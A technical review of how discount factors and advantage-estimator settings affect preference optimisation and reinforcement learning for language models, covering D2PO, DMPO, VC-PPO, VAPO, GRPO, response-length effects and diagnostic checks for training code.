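In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) add a discount to both the preference model and the policy's objective. Their method, D2PO, uses the loss in the third row of the table of discounts, which multiplies each ℓₜ by γᵗ. They chose this loss because DPO changes a model's predictions most at the start of a response, and because models are already confident about later tokens.

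They trained models on two versions of UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. One version kept the original responses, and the other used new responses from the model itself, ranked by a reward model. The table shows results for the second version. Each cell gives the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, followed by the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 technical problems. GPT-4 Turbo judged both.

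| Model | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | D2PO, β = 0.1, γ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 47.6 / 42.4 | 49.9 / 45.2 | 53.5 / 47.3 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 53.4 / 56.7 | 57.1 / 65.2 | 59.7 / 66.4 |
| Mistral NeMo, 12B | 53.3 / 59.0 | 57.3 / 63.6 | 62.1 / 62.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 53.7 / 71.2 | 59.1 / 78.6 | 60.5 / 79.8 |

The paper's abstract reports gains of 5.9 to 8.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.3 to 9.7 points on Arena-Hard. These are D2PO's gains over DPO at β = 0.1. Compared with DPO at β = 0.01, D2PO scores 1.5 to 4.8 points higher on AlpacaEval 2, and between 1.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on Arena-Hard.

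A lower β might have a similar effect because discounting also reduces the average weight on each token. At γ = 0.98, the weights of a 500-token response add up to about 50, so the average weight is 0.1, and a β of 0.1 becomes an effective β of about 0.01. By default, Shao and colleagues also start the decay at the first token of the prompt. A 100-token prompt then multiplies all the weights in the response by 0.13, which lowers the effective β further and makes it depend on prompt length. The derivation doesn't require this, but it worked much better than starting at the response. Part of D2PO's advantage therefore probably comes from the scale of the weights rather than their order. A fair test would start the decay at the response and tune β separately for both methods.

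The results with γ above 1 have the same problem. In training on the models' own responses, γ = 1.01 lowered Llama's Arena-Hard score from 42.4 to 28.1, and Gemma's training collapsed at γ = 1.02. Shao and colleagues conclude that emphasising late tokens is harmful. But at γ = 1.02, the 500th token has almost 20,000 times the weight of the first, so the update is very large as well as weighted towards late tokens.

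Human evaluators compared D2PO with DPO, making 200 judgements on each of two benchmarks. D2PO's win rate, with ties counted as half a win, was 67% on AlpacaEval 2 and 69% on Arena-Hard. D2PO also did less damage to mathematical ability than DPO. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 78.5 to 72.0 with D2PO and to 70.5 with DPO.

The theoretical case for γ = 0.98 is weak. Shao and colleagues bound the loss in undiscounted return by

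2(H − S)R + 2S²DR, where S = (1−γᴴ)/(1−γ)

H is the number of tokens, R is the largest possible reward per token, and D measures the average distance between the learned policy and the best one. The paper infers that some γ between 0 and 1 is optimal. The bound is smallest at S = 1/(2D), so this is true only if D is between 1/(2H) and 1/2. With H = 500 and D = 0.01, the best S is 50, which corresponds to γ = 0.98. But the bound is then 950R, only 5% below the 1,000R that is the most any policy can lose.

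It is also hard to believe that γ = 0.98 per token describes how raters judge answers. The 200th token would count about 2% as much as the first, although a wrong conclusion can ruin an otherwise good answer. A developer could check this by comparing how well the weighted and unweighted implicit rewards predict held-out choices. If the unweighted rewards predict better, the decay may still help training, but it doesn't reflect how the raters discount.

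### Conversations and agents

In a run with several turns, DPO's loss covers only the model's own tokens, because the probability of a reply from a tool or user is the same under both policies and cancels. But the reply's randomness affects the values. The ℓ of a turn contains the average value of the possible next states, while the run continues from only one of them. At γ = 1, the total reward is then

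Σ rₜ = Σ ℓₜ + V(s₀) + Σ [V(sₜ₊₁) − average value of the next state]

The last sum measures luck. If a search tool fails half the time, and the value of the next state is 1 when it works and 0 when it fails, two runs that make the same search can differ by 1 through luck alone. That difference is enough for 73% of raters to prefer the lucky run if they judge by total reward, and DPO would attribute this preference to the model's choices. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) derives a multi-turn DPO loss for models that use external tools. Its implicit reward is the plain sum of log-ratios only when a term of this kind is zero, as it is for tools that always return the same result for the same input, such as a calculator.

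Rafailov and colleagues' derivation shows that the state values cancel when γ = 1 and transitions are deterministic. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* that DPO isn't suited to multi-turn tasks at all, because the partition function Z depends on the current state and so can't cancel. This objection holds in the setting they define, where the discount is below 1 and the environment can respond unpredictably.

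Their method, DMPO, penalises changes in how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted, instead of changes in its action probabilities. Z is then the same for every state. It still doesn't cancel between runs of different lengths, so they also divide each run's score by the sum of its discount weights. The probability of reaching a turn includes the probabilities of all earlier turns, so early turns enter the score repeatedly. For turn t of T, counting from 0, the weight is

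φ(t,T) = γᵗ (1 − γᵀ⁻ᵗ)/(1 − γᵀ)

The table shows the weights in a run of five turns.

| Turn | DPO | γᵗ at γ = 0.9 | DMPO, γ = 0.5 | DMPO, γ = 0.9 | DMPO, γ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

As γ approaches 1, DMPO still weights the last of five turns only a fifth as much as the first, so it doesn't turn into DPO. Shi and colleagues concede that the loss generally only approximates their objective, because each state contains the history that led to it, so the policy can't freely choose how often it visits each state.

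The tests of DMPO covered simulated online shopping, school science experiments and household tasks. The winning runs came from experts and the losing runs from the model. When the losing runs included repeated actions and meaningless text, DMPO had a higher average reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) than DPO in eight of ten comparisons, with differences ranging from −0.041 to +0.025. With cleaner losing runs, DMPO scored 0.701 on shopping and 0.724 on familiar science tasks, compared with 0.698 and 0.685 for a method that uses the DPO loss.

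On the shopping task, a low γ worked best with noisy losing runs and a high γ with clean ones. This suggests that γ mainly reduced the influence of bad data late in the run, so the best value is weak evidence of how much later rewards should count. DPO got worse as the losing runs became longer, while DMPO stayed stable. The gains are small for a method with an extra setting to tune, and the experiments don't separate the effect of the weights from that of the length correction.

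*SDPO* (2025), a method for dialogue agents, handles conversations of unequal length by comparing a selected segment from each instead of the whole conversations. Developers can then make the segments equally long, so that Z cancels without a length correction.

More recent work looks for the turns that matter instead of weighting them by position. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) criticises DPO on whole runs for giving every action the same supervision, whatever it contributed to the outcome. *Turn-level Multiscale Density Ratio Estimation for LLM Agents* (2026) similarly notes that most turns in a failed run can still be correct. Its method mainly lowers the reward of the turns with the key errors and leaves the others almost unchanged. This produces a smaller gap between winning and losing runs than DPO does, which the paper takes as a sign of finer distinctions. A smaller gap could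 also mean the model has learned less from the comparisons, so task performance is the better test.

The criticism of DPO doesn't apply to turns that both runs share. If two runs begin with the same three turns, the ℓ values of those turns are equal and cancel, so training changes only what comes after. Weights of γᵗ preserve this, but DMPO's weights depend on the length of the run. At γ = 0.9, an identical second turn has a weight of 0.76 in a 5-turn run and 0.85 in a 10-turn run. If the longer run lost, training makes that turn less likely, although a shared turn can't explain why one run was better. Developers can test for this by computing the gradient of the loss for a pair with a shared opening. A nonzero gradient for the shared turns means that training is making them more or less likely without evidence from the comparison.

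## Setting the discount and the advantage estimator in the reinforcement learning stage

Developers who train a language model with reinforcement learning usually set two decay parameters, the discount factor γ and the advantage estimator's λ. Although the code multiplies them together, lowering γ changes which responses are best, while lowering λ only changes how the algorithm estimates each token's advantage.

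### Advantages for a response with one final score

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) uses a value model, a network that predicts the future return from the text so far. It first computes a prediction error for every token:

δₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A token's advantage is its own error plus all later errors, with weights that shrink by γλ per step:

Âₜ = δₜ + γλ δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)² δₜ₊₂ + …

Suppose a four-token response has a score of 1 on its last token and a KL penalty of 0.02 on every token. At γ = 1, the advantages are:

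| Token | Reward | Value before it | Prediction error (advantage at λ = 0) | Advantage at λ = 0.95 | Advantage at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.02 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Second | −0.02 | 0.6 | −0.22 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Third | −0.02 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Fourth | 0.98 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The predicted return falls from 0.6 to 0.4 after the second token, so at λ = 0 training makes that token less likely. At λ = 1 the token has a positive advantage, because the remaining rewards add up to 0.94, more than the predicted 0.6. If the value model is accurate, the second token was a mistake and the response recovered by luck. If it isn't, training at λ = 0 makes a good token less likely.

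### What γ removes and what λ removes

With an exact value model, later prediction errors average zero, so every λ gives the same average advantage and a lower λ only reduces noise. A lower γ, however, changes the values themselves. At γ = 0.99, an exact value model predicts the discounted score, so no choice of λ can undo the discounting.

The final score's direct weight in the advantage of a token n steps earlier is (γλ)ⁿ.

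| γ | λ | Direct weight over 100 tokens | Over 1,000 tokens | Can an accurate value model make up the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% | Nothing is lost |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.6% | practically 0 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 0.004% | No |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.2% | practically 0 | Only the part due to λ |

A discount of 1 is workable for text because each response ends and receives its score only once. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that in robot tasks and Atari games, rewards accumulate over a run and returns vary widely. If a text response scores either 1 or −1 and there is no KL penalty, the variance of its return is at most 1, regardless of the response's length.

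The drawback of γ = 1 is that a single token usually has less influence on the outcome of a longer response, while its advantage estimate at λ = 1 is just as noisy. Halving that noise takes four times as many samples. A lower λ reduces the noise with fewer samples, but training then relies on predictions for unfinished text that may be thousands of tokens away from any score.

### When the value model fails on long responses

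Yuan and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition maths with standard PPO. Soon after training began, its answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The answer-checking program was unlikely to favour short answers, so the researchers looked for the cause in the advantages.

One problem is that developers often start the value model from a reward model, since both output a number for a text. A reward model learns to score finished responses and tends to give lower scores to text that breaks off earlier. The predicted value therefore rises as the response continues, which makes the prediction errors positive. These errors add up most for early tokens, so training reinforces those tokens whether or not they were good, and responses get shorter.

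The second problem is training the value model with λ = 0.95. The model's training target is the estimated advantage plus its current prediction, so early in a long response the target consists mostly of the model's own predictions and contains almost none of the final score. Huang and colleagues also started from a reward model and used λ = 0.95, but their summaries had at most 53 tokens. At that length, the first token's target still includes about 7% of the final score directly.

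Yuan and colleagues' remedy, VC-PPO, first trains the value model on responses from a fixed policy. During reinforcement learning, it uses λ = 1 for the value model and a lower λ for the policy. The table shows the percentage of American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) problems solved on the first attempt, with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | λ for the policy | λ for the value model | AIME score |
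|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6 |
| VC-PPO | 0.9 | 1 | 34.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.95 | 1 | 41.3 |
| VC-PPO | 0.99 | 1 | 41.9 |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4 |
| GRPO | No value model | No value model | 35.8 |

They also report a score of 29.4 for VC-PPO without separate λs. Two other scores in that row match those for λ = 1 in both places, so it is probably the same setting. In that case, the experiment shows that policy updates are too noisy at λ = 1, but not how much harm λ = 0.95 does to the value model.

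Yuan and colleagues argue that using any value function adds no bias to the policy update, which is true at λ = 1 because the prediction only serves as a baseline. At a lower λ, errors in later predictions enter the advantage, so the value model has to be accurate. Pretraining the value model for longer doesn't always help. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting.

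In a follow-up, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, make the policy's λ depend on the response length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 l)

This gives a λ of 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000, so the final score directly influences roughly the same fraction of every response. But in a response of 1,000 or 10,000 tokens, its direct weight at the first token is only about two billionths, so the opening still depends on the value model. Below 20 tokens the formula gives a negative λ, so code that handles short responses needs a lower limit on λ.

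| Method | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 5 |
| VAPO without advance training of the value model | 11 |
| VAPO without separate λs | 33 |
| VAPO without length-dependent λ | 45 |
| VAPO | 60 |
| GRPO | 47 |
| DAPO, a refinement of GRPO | 50 |

VAPO's ten-point lead over DAPO comes only partly from the value model. VAPO also trains the language model to imitate its own correct answers, which DAPO doesn't do, and VAPO scores 54 without this training. These experiments used maths problems with checkable answers. A reward model fitted to human comparisons gives finer-grained scores, which may make the value model's task easier.

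### Training without a value model

GRPO, RLOO and ReMax need no value model. ReMax compares a sampled response with the one the model writes when it always picks the most probable token. Suppose four responses to a prompt score 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the ReMax comparison response is wrong.

| Method | Calculation | Advantage of the correct response | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Score minus the average of the other responses | 1 | −0.33 |
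| GRPO | Score minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| ReMax | Score minus that of the comparison response | 1 | 0 |

GRPO uses a single advantage for the whole response. Apart from GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, GAE gives the same form of advantage at γ = λ = 1 if the value model predicts the same number throughout the response and there is no KL penalty.

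*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that crediting each token with the rewards of earlier tokens doesn't change the average update if the response's score is the sum of unknown token rewards. Suppose three tokens have true rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The second token can only affect the remaining 0.7, but training credits it with the full 1. The extra 0.3 depends only on text already written, so it is the same for every possible second token and its effect averages out.

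The theorem allows any discount if the response's score already includes it. If a developer places that score on the last token and applies γ again, a response of T tokens has a return of γᵀ⁻¹ times its score. This is a good reason to use γ = 1 with a reward model fitted to whole responses, because the raters' choices already reflect how they weighed the early and late parts.

The proof concerns averages and doesn't show any reduction in noise. He and colleagues expect PPO to do better on reasoning tasks if its value model is good, because a promising half-finished solution should have a higher baseline than a hopeless one. They propose TRePO, which estimates such baselines by sampling extra continuations from selected points in the response. It needs no value model, but the extra sampling takes a lot of compute.

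Group comparisons fail when all responses to a prompt score the same, because every advantage is then 0. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO on four olympiad problems that it couldn't solve. Its responses soon shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. The team attributes the shortening to the KL penalty, which was the only signal left and tends to be lower for short responses. The penalty can't fully explain why the model began to change, because an unchanged model incurs no penalty at any length.

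### How decay settings affect length

A discount below 1 shrinks a late score towards 0, so it favours shorter responses when the score is positive and longer ones when it is negative. The table uses γ = 0.999.

| Final score | Return from the first token, 500 tokens | 2,000 tokens | Favoured length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 | Short |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −1 | −0.61 | −0.14 | Long |

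Scoring wrong answers as −1 therefore gives the model an incentive to make them longer, while scoring them as 0 does not. Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores also changes this incentive.

Fatemi and colleagues show that a λ below 1 can have a similar effect even at γ = 1, if PPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response. At λ = 0.95, the last prediction error R adds a total of about 20R to the advantages of a long response, regardless of its exact length, and averaging over T tokens reduces this to 20R/T. For a wrong answer with R = −0.5, the result is −0.1 at 100 tokens and −0.01 at 1,000 tokens, so training discourages the longer answer less. Among correct answers, it reinforces the shorter ones more.

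As evidence, they trained a model with PPO on four problems it never solved, scoring −0.5 each time. The loss fell as the responses grew longer, and they conclude that minimising the loss causes the growth. But the formula gives a lower loss for longer responses whatever made them longer, so the correlation doesn't establish the cause. A better test would repeat the training with equal weight for every token in the batch, as *VAPO* does, because this removes the division by T.

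They also warn that at λ = 1, errors from the value model can grow in proportion to length. This is a worst case, but at λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel, so each advantage contains only the error in the prediction at its own token.

### Discounting on purpose to shorten reasoning

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes a discount below 1 as a simple way to control length that remains largely unexplored. One test of it comes from Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with GRPO and gave each response the reward

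γᴷ × correctness + format score

Correctness is 1 or 0, and K is the number of reasoning tokens. The format score rewards putting the reasoning and answer in the right places. Discounting the whole response instead lowered accuracy on school maths problems by about 0.5 to 1 percentage points, because the model sometimes left out required tags or dropped zeros from long numbers.

They prove that for γ close enough to 1, the best policy in a finite set has the highest possible accuracy and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest correct responses. If p is the chance of a correct answer and L the average length of correct responses, the discounted return is approximately

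p (1 − (1−γ)(L−1))

As γ approaches 1, the length term shrinks until it only matters when two policies are equally accurate.

How close γ has to be to 1 depends on the policies available. Suppose one policy solves 90% of problems with 500 tokens each and another solves 88% with 300. The more accurate policy has the higher discounted return only if γ is above about 0.9999. At γ = 0.999, its return is 0.55, compared with 0.65 for the less accurate policy. Ayoub and colleagues also derive a general bound on γ, but for text it is far too close to 1 to be useful. In practice, they search for the lowest γ that keeps training accuracy at the level reached without discounting.

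| Model and test | Accuracy at γ = 1 | Accuracy with discount | Tokens at γ = 1 | Tokens with discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4, AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |

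Responses became 13% to 37% shorter in these tests, with little change in accuracy on the larger tests. The gain on AIME 2025 is less reliable because the exam has only 30 problems. Where it mattered, the researchers also equalized the number of tokens each method used, for example by sampling more responses in the discounted runs. This makes the comparison fair in computation, but it can give the discounted model more attempts at each problem.

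Discounting too strongly can make a model stop early and lose its ability to reason. Ayoub and colleagues penalised movement away from a reference policy to slow such changes, and regularly updated that policy to match the current model. In a sweep with a smaller model, lower values of γ reliably shortened responses but could also reduce accuracy.

A single γ may not suit every reward. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) gives each type of reward its own discount. A low γ worked well for a repetition penalty because it concentrated the penalty near the repeated words. The correctness reward needed a higher γ, because with a low one the model quickly abandoned approaches that didn't seem to lead straight to an answer. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposes training with several discounts, each paired with an instruction such as "Work as quickly as possible",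 so that users could choose how long the model thinks.

Responses can also get shorter without an explicit length penalty. Fatemi and colleagues trained two reasoning models with PPO on just eight maths problems. Average response length across four tests fell from 6,848 to 3,119 tokens for the smaller model and from 5,249 to 3,149 for the larger one. Average accuracy rose slightly, but only because it improved on the multiple-choice science questions. It fell by 1 to 3 percentage points on the three maths tests.

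In contrast, Yuan and colleagues see shrinking responses as the cause of failure, and *VAPO* treats growing length as a sign of progress. The findings are compatible if a model first needs long attempts to discover how to solve problems and can drop unnecessary steps later. Fatemi and colleagues recommend this order, training first on hard problems and then on problems the model can sometimes solve.

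### Responses cut off by the length limit

A response that reaches the length limit has no natural end, and the developer has to decide what it is worth.

| Treatment | What the response is worth | Effect on length | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the text as it stands | Whatever the scorer gives | Usually favours finishing | The score may be meaningless |
| Fixed penalty | A constant such as −1 | Favours finishing | A bad finished response may score even lower |
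| Bootstrapping | The value model's prediction | None if the prediction is right | Too high a prediction rewards endless text |
| Masking | Nothing, because training ignores it | No pressure to finish | The model may not learn to stop |

Ayoub and colleagues use the first treatment, which counts reaching the limit as termination. This works well with an answer checker, because a response without a correct answer scores 0. It is riskier with a reward model that has learned to score text only at an end token.

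For this reason, Huang and colleagues give any summary without an end token a score of −1, which also encourages short summaries. But this is a penalty only if finished summaries score above −1. In one of their examples, a finished summary from the model before reinforcement learning scores −3.4, so at γ = 1 a model that can only write such summaries would do better by never finishing. The score for unfinished responses should be lower than almost all scores for finished ones.

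Bootstrapping from the value model's prediction at the cutoff is appropriate when the limit on response length exists only to save computation during training. But the value model may have seen few scored responses of that length, so its prediction can be poor.

Masking avoids penalizing a good solution that was cut off at the length limit. In GRPO, the developer also has to decide whether a masked response counts towards the group's average reward. If three finished responses score 1, 1 and 0, the average is 0.67 when the masked response is left out and 0.5 when it counts as a 0.

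If many responses reach the limit, the cause may be earlier training. Huang and colleagues warn against using the same token to end responses and to pad them to equal length. Code that ignores padding during fine-tuning will then ignore the end token too, so the model often doesn't learn to stop.

### A discounted critic with an undiscounted actor

Actor-critic algorithms such as PPO train a policy (the actor) alongside a value model (the critic). If the objective has a discount of γ, the correct actor update multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ, counting steps from 0. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) note that most code leaves out this factor but still trains the critic with a discount. Researchers don't know exactly what objective such code optimises.

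One reading is that the true goal is undiscounted and the critic's discount is a useful bias. Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated robots with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They set the critic's γ to 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 or 1, tuned the learning rate for each value and averaged 30 runs. The best value was always below 1, and γ = 1 usually reduced performance. Lower variance explains only part of this, and their experiments suggest that a discounted critic also makes it easier for the network to learn useful features.

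The other reading is that the goal is discounted and the actor update is wrong because it leaves out a discounting factor. Leaving it out may still help by improving what the network learns from later steps. But in tasks designed so that the reward changes sign partway through, the correct update performed better.

In robot tasks, rewards usually arrive throughout the episode. The mismatch has a different effect on text that receives one final score. Suppose a 500-token response scores 1, with γ = 0.99, no KL penalty and no baseline. In the correct update, every token has a weight of γ⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.0066, because the factor for its position and the discount on its future reward always multiply to that value. The usual code gives the first token this same weight but gives the last token a weight of 1, about 150 times the correct weight. He et al. similarly note that a developer who lowers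 γ to emphasise early tokens may end up emphasising late ones.

To shorten responses, it is better to discount the score of the whole response, which gives all tokens equal weight, as Ayoub and colleagues do. They note that verl, a popular training library, discounts format scores along with correctness, so changing its γ setting doesn't reproduce their method.

### Checks to run

The simplest test of the code uses one recorded response with a score of 1, no KL penalty and all predicted values set to 0. With normalisation off, the first token's GAE advantage should be (γλ)ᵀ⁻¹ for a response of T tokens. For a 101-token response, a result of 0.006 matches γ = 1 with λ = 0.95, while 0.37 matches γ = 0.99 with λ = 1. The result depends only on the product γλ, so repeating the test with λ = 1 isolates γ.

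Before sweeping γ in full training runs, a developer can use a fixed set of scored responses to check which rankings would change between two values of γ. For example, if one response scores 1 and another to the same prompt scores 0.8 but is 300 tokens shorter, the shorter one ranks higher when γ is below about 0.9993. The developer can then have people compare a sample of the reversed pairs to see whether they agree with the discounted ranking.

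A sweep of γ should keep λ fixed and cover values that suit the typical response length, such as 0.999 and 0.9999 for 1,000-token responses. Runs should be compared on undiscounted score, length and the share of responses cut off, because discounted returns at different values of γ aren't on the same scale. A separate sweep of λ at γ = 1 shows whether a gain attributed to discounting comes from lower noise instead.

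Plots of reward against length are easy to misread because hard problems often lead to answers that are both long and wrong. Fatemi and colleagues found that one model's correct answers on a maths test averaged 3,518 tokens and its wrong ones 11,519. A downward slope across all problems is therefore normal even at γ = 1. Comparing responses to the same prompt, with right and wrong answers plotted separately, shows the pressure on length more clearly.

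If training uses a value model, plotting the average advantage against token position is also useful. Yuan and colleagues used such a plot to find that early tokens had inflated advantages. A strong slope at the start of training, before the policy has changed, suggests that the value model needs more training before reinforcement learning begins.
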